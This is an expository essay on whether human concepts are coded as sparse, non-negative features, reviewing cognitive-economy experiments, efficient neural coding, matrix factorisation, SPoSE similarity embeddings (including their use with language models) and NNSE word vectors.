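Psychologists had used the term "cognitive economy" long before this, in a different sense. Loterre's *cognitive economy*, an online thesaurus entry, gives the standard example. "Has wings", "flies" and "has feathers" belong to *bird*, and *canary* inherits them, so people don't have to store them again for canaries. The entry cites Collins and Quillian, who tested this idea in 1969 by timing people as they judged sentences. If "has skin" is stored with *animal*, people must go from *canary* to *bird* to *animal* to judge whether a canary has skin, which should take longer than judging whether a canary can sing. Response times fitted this prediction.

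Conrad replied in 1972 that the sentences differed in another way. When people describe a canary, they readily mention singing but seldom mention skin. She collected descriptions to measure how often people mention each property, then separated the effect of that frequency from the effect of distance in the hierarchy. Frequency affected response times far more. People may well store "can fly" separately with canaries, robins and sparrows, even though that is wasteful. The timing results gave no strong reason to think otherwise.

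Even if Collins and Quillian were right, their kind of economy would be awkward for the argument from property lists. Six of Garrard's birds each have their own entry for "can fly". A store with inheritance would keep that entry once, for birds, and add a negative entry for penguins. So the most economical store might look rather unlike a concept-by-property matrix, and it wouldn't be purely positive.

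### Firing rates and baselines

A neuron's firing rate is a number of spikes per second, so it can't be negative. Every spike also uses energy. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) builds on an old hypothesis that neurons carry the necessary information as efficiently as possible. On this view, keeping most neurons quiet most of the time benefits a brain by saving energy.

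A firing rate can't be negative, but it can still represent a negative quantity. A neuron might fire at 10 spikes per second at rest, rise to 15 for warmth and fall to 5 for cold. However, this takes more energy than using two neurons, one for warmth and one for cold. Suppose that temperature is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and that energy is the average of the squared firing rate, a common simplification. A single neuron needs a baseline rate of 1 to avoid going below zero, so it uses 4/3 on average. The two neurons need no baseline and use 1/3 between them, though reading them out takes an additional connection. If the pair's connections are weakened so that their total squared strength matches the single neuron's, the pair has to fire harder to compensate, but it still uses 2/3, half as much as the single neuron.

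Some neurons in the retina form such pairs, called ON and OFF cells, but not every neural code splits a variable this way. Dorrell and colleagues show that the variable's sparsity determines whether splitting is worthwhile, which could explain why dense codes in the retina split while sparse codes in the cortex don't. Similarly, if 5% of concepts have wheels, a neuron for "has wheels" is active for 5% of them, while a partner for "has no wheels" would be active for the other 95% and add no information. This is a better argument against negative facts than the one about storage, although it concerns which neurons should be active rather than what a person knows.

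Olshausen and Field made the best-known case for sparsity in 1996. They took small patches from photographs of natural scenes and had a program find a dictionary, a set of patterns whose weighted sums could rebuild any patch. A penalty kept most of the weights close to zero. The patterns resembled short edges at particular positions and angles, much like those that neurons in the first visual area of the cortex respond to.

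This result supports sparse codes for images, but it doesn't support non-negative ones, because the program could use negative weights. Sparsity also isn't the only possible explanation for the edges. Dorrell and colleagues mention that similar filters appear in networks trained to recognise objects, and that nobody knows under what conditions sparse coding produces them. The result is also about patches of photographs, which are very different from concepts such as "dog".

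Recordings from human neurons provide more direct evidence about concepts. In 2005, Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported on people with epilepsy who had electrodes deep in the temporal lobe for medical reasons. Some neurons responded to very different pictures of one person and to few of the other pictures shown. The best-known of these neurons responded to pictures of Jennifer Aniston. The experiment can't show that each concept has its own neuron, because researchers record few neurons and show few pictures.

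Suppose, for illustration, that each familiar person or thing activates one neuron in 1,000, and that researchers record 50 neurons while showing a patient 100 familiar people and things. About five of the 5,000 combinations will produce a response, probably in five different neurons, so each of these neurons will seem to respond to just one thing. But if the patient knows 10,000 people and things, each neuron responds to about ten, and the researchers happened to show only one of them. If the region has ten million neurons, each person or thing activates 10,000. If each had only one neuron, the chance of finding any of these neurons would be about one in 2,000. Finding such neurons is therefore evidence against the idea that each concept has only one.

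"Sparse" here means that few neurons respond to a given person, not that the brain describes that person with few properties. A neuron that responds to Aniston's face in many photographs is more like a label for her than a property such as "has wings", which applies to robins, bats and aeroplanes.

### Why a dense code has no preferred axes

The mathematical argument starts by writing a table of data as a product of two smaller tables:

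X = AD.

Each row of X is a word or an image, each row of D is a dictionary entry, and A holds the weights on those entries. Suppose the columns of X are wings, feathers and wheels, and the dictionary entries are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A robin has wings and feathers but no wheels, which matches the first entry, so its row in A is (1, 0). A bicycle's row is (0, 1).

Many other pairs of A and D give the same X. For any matrix B that has an inverse, AB and B⁻¹D work just as well, because B and its inverse cancel. One such change is the 45-degree rotation, the kind that would leave Garrard's clusters intact. It moves the robin to about (0.71, 0.71) and the bicycle to about (−0.71, 0.71) but keeps every dot product. A model that has to reproduce only those numbers has no reason to prefer one set of axes to the other. (Singular value decomposition does choose axes, but only by how much of the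 variation each one captures.)

The rotation makes one value negative and raises the sum of absolute values from 1 to 1.41 for each word. Researchers usually make codes sparse by penalising this sum, because minimising the number of non-zero values is much harder. They also have to limit the size of the dictionary entries, or a program could halve every weight and double every entry, reducing the penalty without making the code any sparser. With that limit, either the penalty or a ban on negative weights rules out the rotated version. For these two words, each constraint picks out the original axes, apart from trivial changes such as swapping them.

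The example works because each word lies exactly on an axis. If the words are instead at (2, 1) and (1, 2), a turn of 10 degrees moves them to about (1.80, 1.33) and (0.64, 2.14). No value is negative, so the non-negativity constraint allows the turn. The sparsity penalty, which is the total of the absolute values, falls from 6 to about 5.91. It is lowest, at about 5.37, when either word reaches an axis. Two different sets of axes therefore have the same lowest penalty, and neither is the original set. A sparse method always favours some axes over others, but this doesn't guarantee that the favoured axes mean anything.

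### When non-negative parts are the right parts

Lee and Seung popularised the strictest version of this factorisation, non-negative matrix factorisation, in 1999. It allows no negative numbers in the weights or the dictionary. When they applied it to photographs of faces, the dictionary entries looked like parts such as noses and mouths. Methods that allow subtraction produced entries that looked like ghostly whole faces, because they can add too much in one place and cancel the excess with another entry. Without subtraction, an entry that contains a moustache can only go into faces that have one.

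*When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (Donoho and Stodden, 2003) examines when the method finds the parts that produced the data. All the non-negative mixtures of the dictionary entries form a cone, with one entry along each edge, and the factorisation fits the data if the cone contains every data point. A slightly wider cone would contain them too, so there are infinitely many solutions if only the weights have to be non-negative. Murphy and colleagues constrained only the weights, so their method depends on the sparsity penalty to choose among these solutions.

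Making the dictionary non-negative as well stops the cone from widening past the axes. This determines the dictionary if the data reach the axes, but not if every number in the data is above zero. For the points (2, 1) and (1, 2), the dictionary could be (1, 0) and (0, 1), the two points themselves, or any pair of directions between those two choices. Property norms have plenty of zeros, so they at least avoid this failure.

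Donoho and Stodden proved that the solution is unique if the data are sums of non-negative parts, each part has at least one pixel that no other part uses, and the data include every combination of the parts. To test this, they drew 256 small images of a stick figure, one for every combination of four limbs in four positions each. Lee and Seung's algorithm recovered each limb in each position, 16 parts in all. It failed on the torso, which is the same in every picture, and left traces of it in several of the limbs. Since the torso never appears without limbs, nothing in the data shows that it is a separate part.

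Concepts meet the first two conditions only loosely and the third hardly at all. Some properties do seem to point to a single group, as feathers do to birds. But the third condition would require every combination of properties to occur, including things with feathers and wheels, or leaves and an engine. Properties that every animal shares, such as having blood, pose the same problem as the torso. The three conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and Donoho and Stodden give another case in which the solution is unique. A factorisation of word data could therefore still find the right parts, though their theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

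### Adding a cost for energy

Non-negativity has a stronger effect on a code when activity uses energy. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) asked which non-negative code uses the least energy when the world varies in several independent ways, or factors. Suppose the factors are size and temperature, each equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. A neuron that encodes size alone needs a baseline of 1 to keep its activity from going negative. A neuron that encodes 0.8 × size − 0.6 × temperature needs a baseline of 1.4, because the smallest size and the highest temperature can occur together. Each neuron's average energy is its variance, 1/3 in both cases, plus the square of its baseline. Two neurons that each encode a single factor therefore use 2 × (1/3 + 1), or about 2.67, while two mixed neurons that carry the same information use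 2 × (1/3 + 1.96), or about 4.59.

A second theorem extends this to a network that never receives the factors directly and has to predict data in which they are mixed. If the strength of the network's output connections also has a fixed limit, the most economical code still has each neuron represent at most one factor. In simulations with six independent factors, Whittington and colleagues found that networks separated the factors only when they combined non-negativity with penalties on both activity and connections.

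A sparsity penalty didn't separate these factors. When size and temperature are on their own axes, the average sum of absolute values is 1. After a rotation of 45 degrees it is about 0.94, so the mixture has the lower penalty. The same rotation raised the sum for the robin and the bicycle because those words lie on the axes. Independent factors instead fill a square, and the rotation lowers the sum at its corners by moving them onto the axes. When Whittington and colleagues used six categories instead, only one of which could apply at a time, a sparsity penalty did separate them. The case for sparsity is therefore good where most values are zero, as with wheels and feathers, but poor for qualities that everything has to some degree, such as size.

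The energy result also has conditions. As first published, the second theorem omitted the requirement that each neuron's activity be a linear function of the factors. Jacob Zavatone-Veth spotted the error, and the corrected version includes a counterexample to the original. It takes two mixtures of the factors and gives each a pair of neurons, one for positive values and one for negative values, like the pairs for warmth and cold. Every neuron responds to a mix of factors, but the code uses half the energy of the best linear one. Pairs for the unmixed factors would use exactly as much energy, so minimising energy no longer favours either code once neurons can split a quantity this way. Whittington and colleagues did find separation in nonlinear networks, but their evidence for it comes from simulations rather than the theorem.

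The factors also don't have to be fully independent. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) worked out exactly when the linear version separates them. This depends mostly on whether the factors can reach their extremes together. Suppose that size and loudness are uncorrelated and each goes down to −1. If something is both as small and as quiet as possible, a neuron that adds them needs a baseline of 2. Its squared baseline is 2² = 4, compared with a total of 1² + 1² = 2 for two separate neurons. If the lowest total is instead −1.2, the mixed neuron's squared baseline is only 1.2² = 1.44, so mixing is more efficient. In one of their experiments, removing a single data point turned a separated code into a mixed one.

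The full condition also depends on correlations, which are often strong between listed properties. Suppose that 20% of the things in a table have wings, 15% have feathers, and everything with feathers also has wings. The condition then fails by a wide margin, even though aeroplanes and bats have wings without feathers. The most efficient non-negative code would contain at least one unit that mixes the two properties, whereas the property norms have a separate column for each.

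## Sparse positive dimensions learned from similarity judgments

Judging that an owl is more like a duck than a hammer depends on what a person knows about all three, even though the person lists no properties. If researchers could recover sparse, positive dimensions from many such judgments, the argument from property lists would have support that doesn't depend on forms, prompts or cut-offs. Several studies report such dimensions, but how strongly they support the argument depends on how much of the pattern came from the judgments and how much from the method.

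### Similarity as shared features

In *Features of Similarity* (1977), the psychologist Amos Tversky treated each thing as a set of features. In his contrast model, shared features make two things more similar, and features that only one of them has make them less similar:

s(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A).

*A* and *B* are the two sets of features, *f* measures how much a set of features matters, and θ, α and β are weights that can't be negative. Suppose that *f* counts features, θ is 1, and α and β are 0.5. An owl that has wings, has feathers and hunts at night shares two features with a duck that has wings, has feathers and lays eggs. Each has one feature the other lacks, so their similarity is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1. A hammer with a handle and a metal head shares no features with the owl, so their similarity is 0 − 1.5 − 1 = −2.5.

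If α is larger than β, the order of the comparison matters. Tversky used this to explain why people prefer to say that North Korea is similar to China rather than the reverse. The country they know less about has fewer features to subtract when it comes first.

No feature in this model has a negative value, but a missing feature can still lower similarity, because the formula subtracts the features that one thing has and the other lacks. A purely positive description is therefore compatible with people noticing what is missing.

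Tversky's model needs someone to supply the features. Additive clustering, which Shepard and Arabie published in 1979, instead infers them from a table of similarities. It leaves out the subtraction:

s(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ pᵢₖ pⱼₖ.

Here *pᵢₖ* is 1 if thing *i* has feature *k* and 0 if it doesn't, and *wₖ* is the weight of that feature. The similarity of two things is the total weight of the features they share. Shepard and Arabie built positivity into the model by requiring the weights to be non-negative.

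### From odd-one-out choices to vectors

*Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (Zheng, Baker and colleagues, 2019) introduced sparse positive similarity embedding, or SPoSE. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw unlabelled photographs of three objects and chose the one least similar to the other two, thereby choosing the most similar pair. The third object affects which similarities matter. People might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, because tomatoes and milk are both food. If the other objects are a lipstick and a rock, they might pair the tomato with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because people can throw both.

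The 1,854 objects form about 1.06 billion possible triplets, and Zheng and colleagues had judgments on 1,450,119 of them, about 0.14%. To generalise from so few, their program, SPoSE, gives every object a vector of 90 non-negative numbers. The similarity *S* of two objects is the dot product of their vectors, found by multiplying their values on each dimension and adding the results. If every value were either zero or the square root of its dimension's weight, this would be the additive clustering formula, so SPoSE is close to a version of additive clustering in which features come in degrees.

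The probability that people pair *i* with *j*, leaving out *k*, is then

P(i, j) = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / [exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)].

In an invented example with two dimensions, "animal" and "metal", the owl is (2, 0), the duck is (1.5, 0), and the hammer and the bicycle are both (0, 1). Given the owl, the duck and the hammer, the formula predicts that 91% of people will pick the hammer as the odd one out, because the owl and the duck have a similarity of 3 and each has a similarity of 0 with the hammer. Given the owl, the hammer and the bicycle, it predicts that only 58% will pick the owl, because the two metal objects have a similarity of 1.

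The program adjusts all the vectors to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, subject to a penalty proportional to the sum of all the values. The penalty shrinks each value towards zero unless a larger value makes the choices sufficiently more probable. Zheng and colleagues then discarded the dimensions that were close to zero for nearly every object, which left 49.

Because the vectors are sparse, the formula behaves differently for different triplets. If two objects are animals and the third is a tool, the animals share several dimensions that the tool lacks, so the number of shared dimensions mostly decides the outcome. If all three are animals, they share most of their dimensions, and the outcome depends on how high each value is.

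### How well the dimensions work

Zheng and colleagues tested the SPoSE vectors on 614 new triplets, each judged by at least 20 people. The vectors predicted 63.7% of the choices, compared with 33.3% for guessing. People disagree about many triplets, so even a model that always gave the most popular answer would have been right only 67.3% of the time. This limit is called the noise ceiling. SPoSE's improvement over guessing was about 89% of the largest improvement possible.

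The ceiling applies to models that treat everyone alike. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) expanded the data to 4.70 million judgments from 12,340 people and gave some participants the same triplet twice (*THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*). Those participants' answers were consistent enough to put the ceiling for a single person at about 86%. That is probably too high, since the repeat came only 16 to 20 triplets later and people may have remembered their answer. But the result suggests that individuals differ in ways that one set of vectors for everybody can't capture.

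The dimensions are also easy to name. In *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgments*, Hebart, Zheng and colleagues (2020) aimed to find the "core dimensions" of objects. According to Riesenhuber's commentary on the study, *How the mind sees the world* (2020), participants gave most of the 49 dimensions consistent labels, such as "food-related" or "red". Other participants rated objects on dimensions they knew only from example pictures, and those ratings also helped predict which objects people would find similar.

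The median object has non-zero values on 14 of the 49 dimensions, with a range from 3 to 29. Riesenhuber reports that the 6 to 11 most important dimensions for each object are enough for 95% to 99% of the model's performance. The median of 14 is close to the average of 13.4 properties in McRae's norms, but both counts depend on settings that researchers chose, a penalty for the learned dimensions and a cut-off for the norms. The densities also differ greatly. About 29% of the values are non-zero for the median object, more than 50 times the density of McRae's matrix.

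The number of dimensions is less stable than the accuracy. Hebart, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting human perceived similarity across a wide range of object categories*, found 36 dimensions with 831,960 judgments. The count rose to 49 with 1.45 million judgments and to 66 with 4.70 million. Overall accuracy didn't improve between the last two, at 64.6% for the 49-dimension vectors and 64.1% for the 66-dimension vectors, although the latter did better at similarities within some categories.

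The penalty probably explains part of this growth. Suppose an object has a value of 1 on each of two nearly identical dimensions, such as "plant-related" and "green". Merging them into one dimension with a value of 1.41 preserves the dot products, since 1.41² is about 2, but lowers the penalty from 2 to 1.41. The dimensions stay merged until enough choices distinguish green things from plants. The two dimensions did separate in the largest data set.

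Gauthaman and Bonner (2025), in *Shared high-dimensional latent structure in the neural and mental representations of objects*, looked for a natural limit to the number of dimensions. They found that the 66 dimensions are correlated with one another, so they re-described the vectors using uncorrelated axes, ordered by how much variation each accounts for. This amount declined smoothly from axis to axis, without a sharp drop after which the remaining axes could count as noise. They expect relaxing the sparsity and positivity constraints to reveal many more dimensions, but they haven't yet tested this.

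### Was positivity found or assumed?

Zheng and colleagues assumed positivity, making the values non-negative so that people could read each one as the degree to which something is present, and cited Murphy and colleagues for the idea. They added the sparsity penalty because they expected sparse dimensions, citing McRae's property norms. The property lists are thus one reason the SPoSE vectors are sparse, so citing the vectors as independent confirmation of the lists is circular.

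Accurate predictions don't confirm the assumption of non-negativity, because a non-negative code can make the same predictions as any other code. Suppose a code has negative numbers, and the lowest similarity between two objects is −5. Adding 5 to every similarity makes them all non-negative. The choice probabilities stay the same, because every term in the formula is multiplied by the same amount. A non-negative code can produce these new similarities by giving each pair of objects its own dimension, on which both objects have the square root of their new similarity and every other object has zero. The dot product of any two objects then equals their new similarity.

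This code is non-negative, extremely sparse, and exactly as accurate as the code it reproduces, but it needs about 1.7 million dimensions for 1,854 objects, so it is useless as a description. The SPoSE results show that only a few dozen non-negative dimensions come close to the accuracy ceiling, which nothing in the method guaranteed.

A signed code might do as well with fewer dimensions, or slightly better with the same number. Testing this would require fitting the same model with and without the ban on negative values. Zheng and colleagues instead compared SPoSE with vectors that others had built from text. Dense vectors with 300 dimensions predicted 49.3% of the choices, and the sparse, non-negative vectors of Murphy and colleagues, with 2,500 dimensions, predicted 49.1%. With only 50 dimensions each, the dense vectors predicted 48.6% and the sparse vectors 39.7%. These results give no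 sign that sparse, positive vectors predict similarity better, but the comparison isn't clean because only 129 of the test triplets were available for the sparse vectors.

Another comparison varies the kind of sparsity. Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022), in *VICE*, noticed that the values on SPoSE's two most important dimensions didn't follow the smooth decline that its penalty favours. Many were near zero, and the rest spread over a wide range. Their own method, VICE, is built for this pattern. It models whether a dimension applies to an object separately from how strongly it applies, and it estimates the uncertainty of each value. It also sets negative values to zero before calculating similarities, so, like SPoSE, it compares objects using only non-negative values. The numbers of dimensions below are averages over 20 fits.

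| Items | SPoSE accuracy | VICE accuracy | Noise ceiling | SPoSE dimensions | VICE dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,854 objects | 63.7% | 63.8% | 67.3% | 52 | 44 |
| 2,372 adjectives | 56.2% | 55.9% | 60.7% | 22 | 21 |
| 36 foods | 69.8% | 69.3% | not given | 16 | 5 |

None of the differences in accuracy is statistically significant. VICE did much better with only 5% or 10% of the object data, so the form of the sparsity assumption matters most when there is little evidence to correct it. Many of the adjectives have opposites. One of their dimensions appears to represent negative valence, so a word for something bad gets a high positive value on it. This handles opposites in the same way as giving hot and cold separate columns.

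On the object data, SPoSE falls only 3.6 percentage points short of the ceiling, so removing the positivity constraint could hardly improve accuracy by more than that. The constraint is also useful because, together with the sparsity penalty, it largely fixes the axes, which could rotate freely if only the dot products mattered. When Zheng and colleagues repeated their fit from different random starting points, about 39 of the roughly 49 dimensions matched closely between any two fits.

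The positivity constraint also makes dimensions easier to name, since each has only one end to describe. But people can label two-ended dimensions too. In *Neural and behavioral signatures of the multidimensionality of manipulable object processing*, participants saw ten objects from each extreme of a dimension and suggested labels for the difference between them. Comparing how well people agree on labels for one-ended and two-ended dimensions would directly test whether positivity helps.

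Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data*, describe a newer method that derives non-negative dimensions directly from a table of similarities. They report that, on real data, these dimensions match those from methods designed for a single kind of task. They also tested the method on made-up data whose true dimensions they knew. It recovered those dimensions accurately when each item belonged to only a few, and less accurately when items were spread across many. If human concepts were dense, then, such a method would still return non-negative dimensions, but they might not be the right ones.

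### The same task for machines

A language model can do the odd-one-out task given the names of three objects, and a multimodal model can do it with pictures. In a 2025 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Du and colleagues collected choices from ChatGPT-3.5 and the multimodal Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, both now old models. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they analysed 4.7 million judgments and used SPoSE to derive 66 dimensions for each model. Many were easy to interpret, such as "animal-related" and "fine-grained pattern". The models' vectors aligned strongly with the human ones, and with activity in brain regions that respond selectively to faces and places.

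Researchers can also skip the SPoSE step and calculate similarities from a model's internal vectors. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) did this with language models and found that these similarities predicted human choices, but less accurately than the ceiling of 67.67%. The humans had judged photographs, which may explain some of the gap.

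Vision networks differ more clearly from people in what their dimensions represent. Mahner and colleagues (2024) applied the same two constraints to networks and people, and found many network dimensions that people could interpret. But visual dimensions dominated in the networks, whereas dimensions of meaning dominated in people. Even the network dimensions that seemed to match human ones did so only approximately, and were less consistent than their labels suggested. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) had earlier found that a vision network's size and architecture had almost no effect on how well it matched human choices, while its training data and training objective mattered much more. Networks represented food and animals well, but not royal or sports-related objects.

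A good match can also be misleading. Muttenthaler and colleagues improved the match substantially by applying a linear transformation, which stretches and mixes a network's dimensions to fit human answers. Avitan and Golan (2025) examined this practice with 20 vision models and 4.5 million human judgments in *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation: When the Best-Fitting Model Isn't the Right One*. In a model-recovery test, they generated answers from a known model and checked whether their analysis identified that model as the source. Sometimes a different model fit the answers best.

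The fact that human and machine dimensions are both sparse and positive is no evidence of similarity, because SPoSE would return sparse, positive dimensions for either. The evidence lies in which objects score highly on which dimensions. If a machine's choices produce an "animal-related" dimension with nearly the same objects at the top as the human one, the two must group animals in similar ways. (A language model has learned from what people write, so some agreement of this kind is to be expected.)

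Even perfect agreement wouldn't show how the machine stores concepts. Rotation preserves dot products, so a machine could store the 66 human dimensions in a rotated, dense form with negative values and still make the same choices. SPoSE would then recover the sparse, positive dimensions from those choices, apart from noise. For the same reason, the dimensions SPoSE recovers from people's choices don't show how people store concepts.

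Some recent work treats the dimensions as more than a convenient description. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) measures language models against the human SPoSE vectors, which it calls a "ground-truth human semantic space". *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) uses the vectors to make multimodal models more human-like. It attributes both sparsity and non-negativity to the penalty on absolute values, and concludes that the dimensions reveal the structure of human cognition. But that penalty treats 3 and −3 alike, so it can't produce non-negativity, which comes from a separate rule. Training a model towards these vectors may well bring its similarity judgments closer to people's, but a model could make the same choices by reproducing only the vectors' dot products, without the individual dimensions.

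## Word vectors built to be sparse and non-negative

SPoSE's ban on negative values came from earlier work on word vectors, in which computer scientists first applied the argument from property lists. In the 2010s, much language software represented each word as a fixed row of numbers, which other programs used to sort news articles or judge whether a film review was favourable. These rows were usually dense, and Murphy and colleagues and several later groups tried to make them sparse and non-negative without making them less useful. Language models have since replaced these vectors, but the old experiments are still worth reading because a few of them come close to testing sparsity and non-negativity separately.

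### From web pages to word weights

Murphy and colleagues called their method Non-Negative Sparse Embedding, or NNSE. They started with a large collection of English web pages. They recorded which of 10 million documents each word appears in, and counted its grammatical links to other words in 16 billion words of text. *Coach*, for example, gets one count when "successful" modifies it and another when it is the object of "fire". They dropped grammatical links that occurred fewer than 20 times.

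Raw counts mostly reflect how common words are, so the next step compares each count with what chance would produce. Positive pointwise mutual information does this for a word *w* and a context *f*:

PPMI(*w*, *f*) = max(0, log [*p*(*w*, *f*) / (*p*(*w*) *p*(*f*))]).

If chance predicts two occurrences of "ripe" with *pear* and the text contains 40, the ratio is 20 and its natural logarithm is about 3.0. If chance predicts 100 occurrences of "new" with *pear* and the text contains 25, the logarithm is about −1.4, and the formula replaces it with zero. A zero can therefore mean that two words occur together less often than chance predicts, that they never occur together, or that the pair falls below the cut-off, much as an empty cell in the property norms can mean that a property is false or that it went unmentioned. Murphy and colleagues chose this measure because it had worked well in earlier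 comparisons, not because of how people describe things.

The table is already sparse and non-negative at this point, but it doesn't bring synonyms together because it keeps contexts separate. Murphy and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition to reduce the document table and the grammar table to 1,000 dimensions each, then joined the results. This gave each of the 35,560 words a dense vector of 2,000 positive and negative numbers.

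The last step recodes those numbers. Write *x*ᵢ for the 2,000 numbers of word *i*, *D* for the dictionary and *a*ᵢ for the word's weights on the dictionary entries. NNSE looks for the weights and dictionary that minimise

Σᵢ ( ‖*x*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ*D*‖² + λ Σₖ *a*ᵢₖ ), with every *a*ᵢₖ ≥ 0.

The first term is the error in rebuilding the word, and the second is a penalty on the total weight, with λ set to 0.05. No dictionary entry may be longer than 1. The weights *a*ᵢ become the word's new vector.

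A case with one dictionary entry shows where the zeros come from. If a word lies at position *x* along an entry of length 1, its best weight is *x* − λ/2, or *x* − 0.025 here, and zero if that is negative. A word at 0.5 gets a weight of 0.475, and a word at 0.02 gets exactly zero. A word at −0.5 also gets zero because negative weights are banned. Without that ban, the penalty would give it −0.475.

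The non-negativity constraint applies only to the weights, so NNSE describes each word as a sum of dictionary vectors, with none subtracted. The dictionary itself needs some negative entries, because sums of non-negative entries could not reproduce the negative numbers in *x*ᵢ.

### How many dimensions a word uses

When Murphy and colleagues fitted NNSE with 50, 300 and 1,000 dimensions, the average word had non-zero weights on 9.0, 28.8 and 51.1 of them, respectively. The paper reports that 99.95% of the weights in the largest version are zero, but that would mean an average of only 0.5 non-zero weights per word. The average of 51.1 implies that 94.9% are zero, as does the paper's figure for the average number of words per dimension.

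The length of a description in this model therefore depends on how many dimensions the researchers allow. In the version with 1,000 dimensions, which performed best on their tasks, the average word uses more than twice as many dimensions as the 10 to 20 characteristics that Murphy and colleagues cite from the norms.

These three tasks compared the vectors with human judgments: sorting nouns into categories, rating the similarity of word pairs, and picking synonyms in 80 questions from an English exam. The best scores for NNSE and the dense vectors were about the same, but NNSE needed far more dimensions to reach them.

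The best sparse and dense models were also almost equally accurate in a test with brain scans. Nine people had thought of properties for 60 everyday things while lying in a scanner. Murphy and colleagues used the word vectors to predict brain activity for two things at a time, both left out of the fitting, then checked whether they could use the predictions to match each scan to the right thing. If sparse, positive vectors were closer to how people store concepts, they might have done better here, but noise in the scans may have limited both models.

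### The word intrusion test

People found individual dimensions much easier to interpret when the vectors were sparse. Murphy and colleagues measured this with the word intrusion test, which other researchers had devised in 2009 for programs that sort words into topics. They took the five words with the highest values on a dimension and added an intruder, a word from the bottom half of that dimension that ranks in the top 10% on another. In the set *bathroom, closet, attic, balcony, quickly, toilet*, the intruder is *quickly*. Three Mechanical Turk workers tried to pick out the intruder in each set, and the majority answer counted. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

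With 300 dimensions, people found the intruder in 92.33% of the NNSE sets and 46.33% of the sets from dense vectors. The paper's other scores are 72% and 85.67% for NNSE, and 44% and 27.67% for dense vectors. It describes one question per dimension, up to a maximum of 300, so a score for 50 dimensions has to be a multiple of 2%. That puts the scores in this order:

| Dimensions | Active per word (NNSE) | Density (NNSE) | Intruder found, NNSE | Intruder found, dense |
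|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.0 | 18% | 72% | 44% |
| 300 | 28.8 | 9.6% | 92.33% | 46.33% |
| 1,000 | 51.1 | 5.1% | 85.67% | 27.67% |

NNSE was most readable at 300 dimensions but performed best on tasks at 1,000. The fairest comparison uses a size at which each method performs well, and the difference is still large, with 85.67% for NNSE at 1,000 dimensions and 46.33% for dense vectors at 300.

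The test has two weaknesses, though. It uses only the top five words to determine whether a dimension is readable, but at 300 dimensions, the average NNSE dimension is non-zero for about 3,400 words. It also ignores the negative end of dense dimensions. Singular value decomposition assigns signs arbitrarily, so a dimension could fail because its readable end happened to be the negative one.

### Topics and classes instead of properties

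What the dimensions contain is a separate question from whether their top words go together. Murphy and colleagues print the five heaviest dimensions for *pear* and *motorbike*, each with its highest-ranking words, some of which are shown here:

| Word | Weight | Some of the top words on the dimension |
|---|---|---|
| pear | 0.84 | raspberry, peach, mango |
| | 0.25 | peaches, apricots, cherries |
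| | 0.10 | birch, fir, spruce |
| | 0.08 | falafel, brownie, pretzel |
| | 0.07 | patties, slices, cubes |
| motorbike | 0.69 | bike, harley, cycling |
| | 0.35 | canoe, raft, scooter |
| | 0.15 | sedan, dealership, convertible |
| | 0.10 | attorney, malpractice, lawyer |
| | 0.08 | speedway, nascar, racing |

This is far more readable than the dense *pear* vector, but no dimension corresponds to "is sweet", "is green" or "has two wheels". The dimensions are groups of similar words or topics that come up in the same texts. *Pear* has separate dimensions for singular and plural fruit words, presumably because their grammatical links differ. *Motorbike* has a dimension for lawyers, which nobody would list as a property of a motorbike, because people who write about motorbikes often write about accidents.

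The original argument was that a code should store only positive facts. NNSE stores only positive numbers, but a weight of 0.10 on the lawyer dimension in the vector for "motorbike" isn't a fact about motorbikes in the way that "has an engine" is. NNSE vectors resemble property lists in the form of their numbers, which the method imposes, but much less in what those numbers represent.

Murphy and colleagues contrast their model, which can't do the listing task, with Strudel, an earlier program that extracts descriptive words from text. Strudel's entry for *motorbike* includes "rider", "sidecar", "road" and "helmet", which is closer to what a person might write. But they point out that Strudel doesn't merge different labels for the same property, as psychologists do by hand when they change "yummy" to "tasty".

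### Converting dense vectors into sparse ones

NNSE needed its own tables of counts, but by 2015 many researchers were using ready-made dense vectors from neural methods such as word2vec. In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015) converted such vectors directly into sparse ones. Their objective has the same two main terms as NNSE's: the error in rebuilding each vector and a penalty on the absolute values of its weights. It replaces NNSE's cap on the dictionary's entries with a mild penalty on the dictionary. The new vectors are ten or twenty times as long as the old ones, for example 3,000 dimensions instead of 300, and 91% to 98% of their values are zero.

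People judged the main version of the sparse vectors, which allows negative weights. They had to pick the intruder from a set that also contained four top words, so guessing would give 20% accuracy. Three judges averaged 57% on the original vectors and 71% on the sparse ones. Non-negativity can't explain that gain, because both kinds of vectors had negative weights.

The sparse vectors also did better on seven tasks, such as judging the tone of film reviews and sorting questions by type, with an average score of 75.2 against 71.0. Some of this gain may come from the vectors' length rather than their sparsity, because a simple classifier can usually do more with 3,000 numbers than with 300. When Faruqui and colleagues varied the length for one set of vectors, the average rose steadily until the vectors were ten times as long as the originals. When they kept the original length and replaced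 each number with 1, 0 or −1 according to its size, the average fell to 69.8.

Another version allows no negative weights and then changes every non-zero weight to 1, which leaves a row of ones and zeros like those Garrard and colleagues made from their lists. These vectors scored slightly higher still, at 75.8, so the size of each weight hardly mattered for these tasks.

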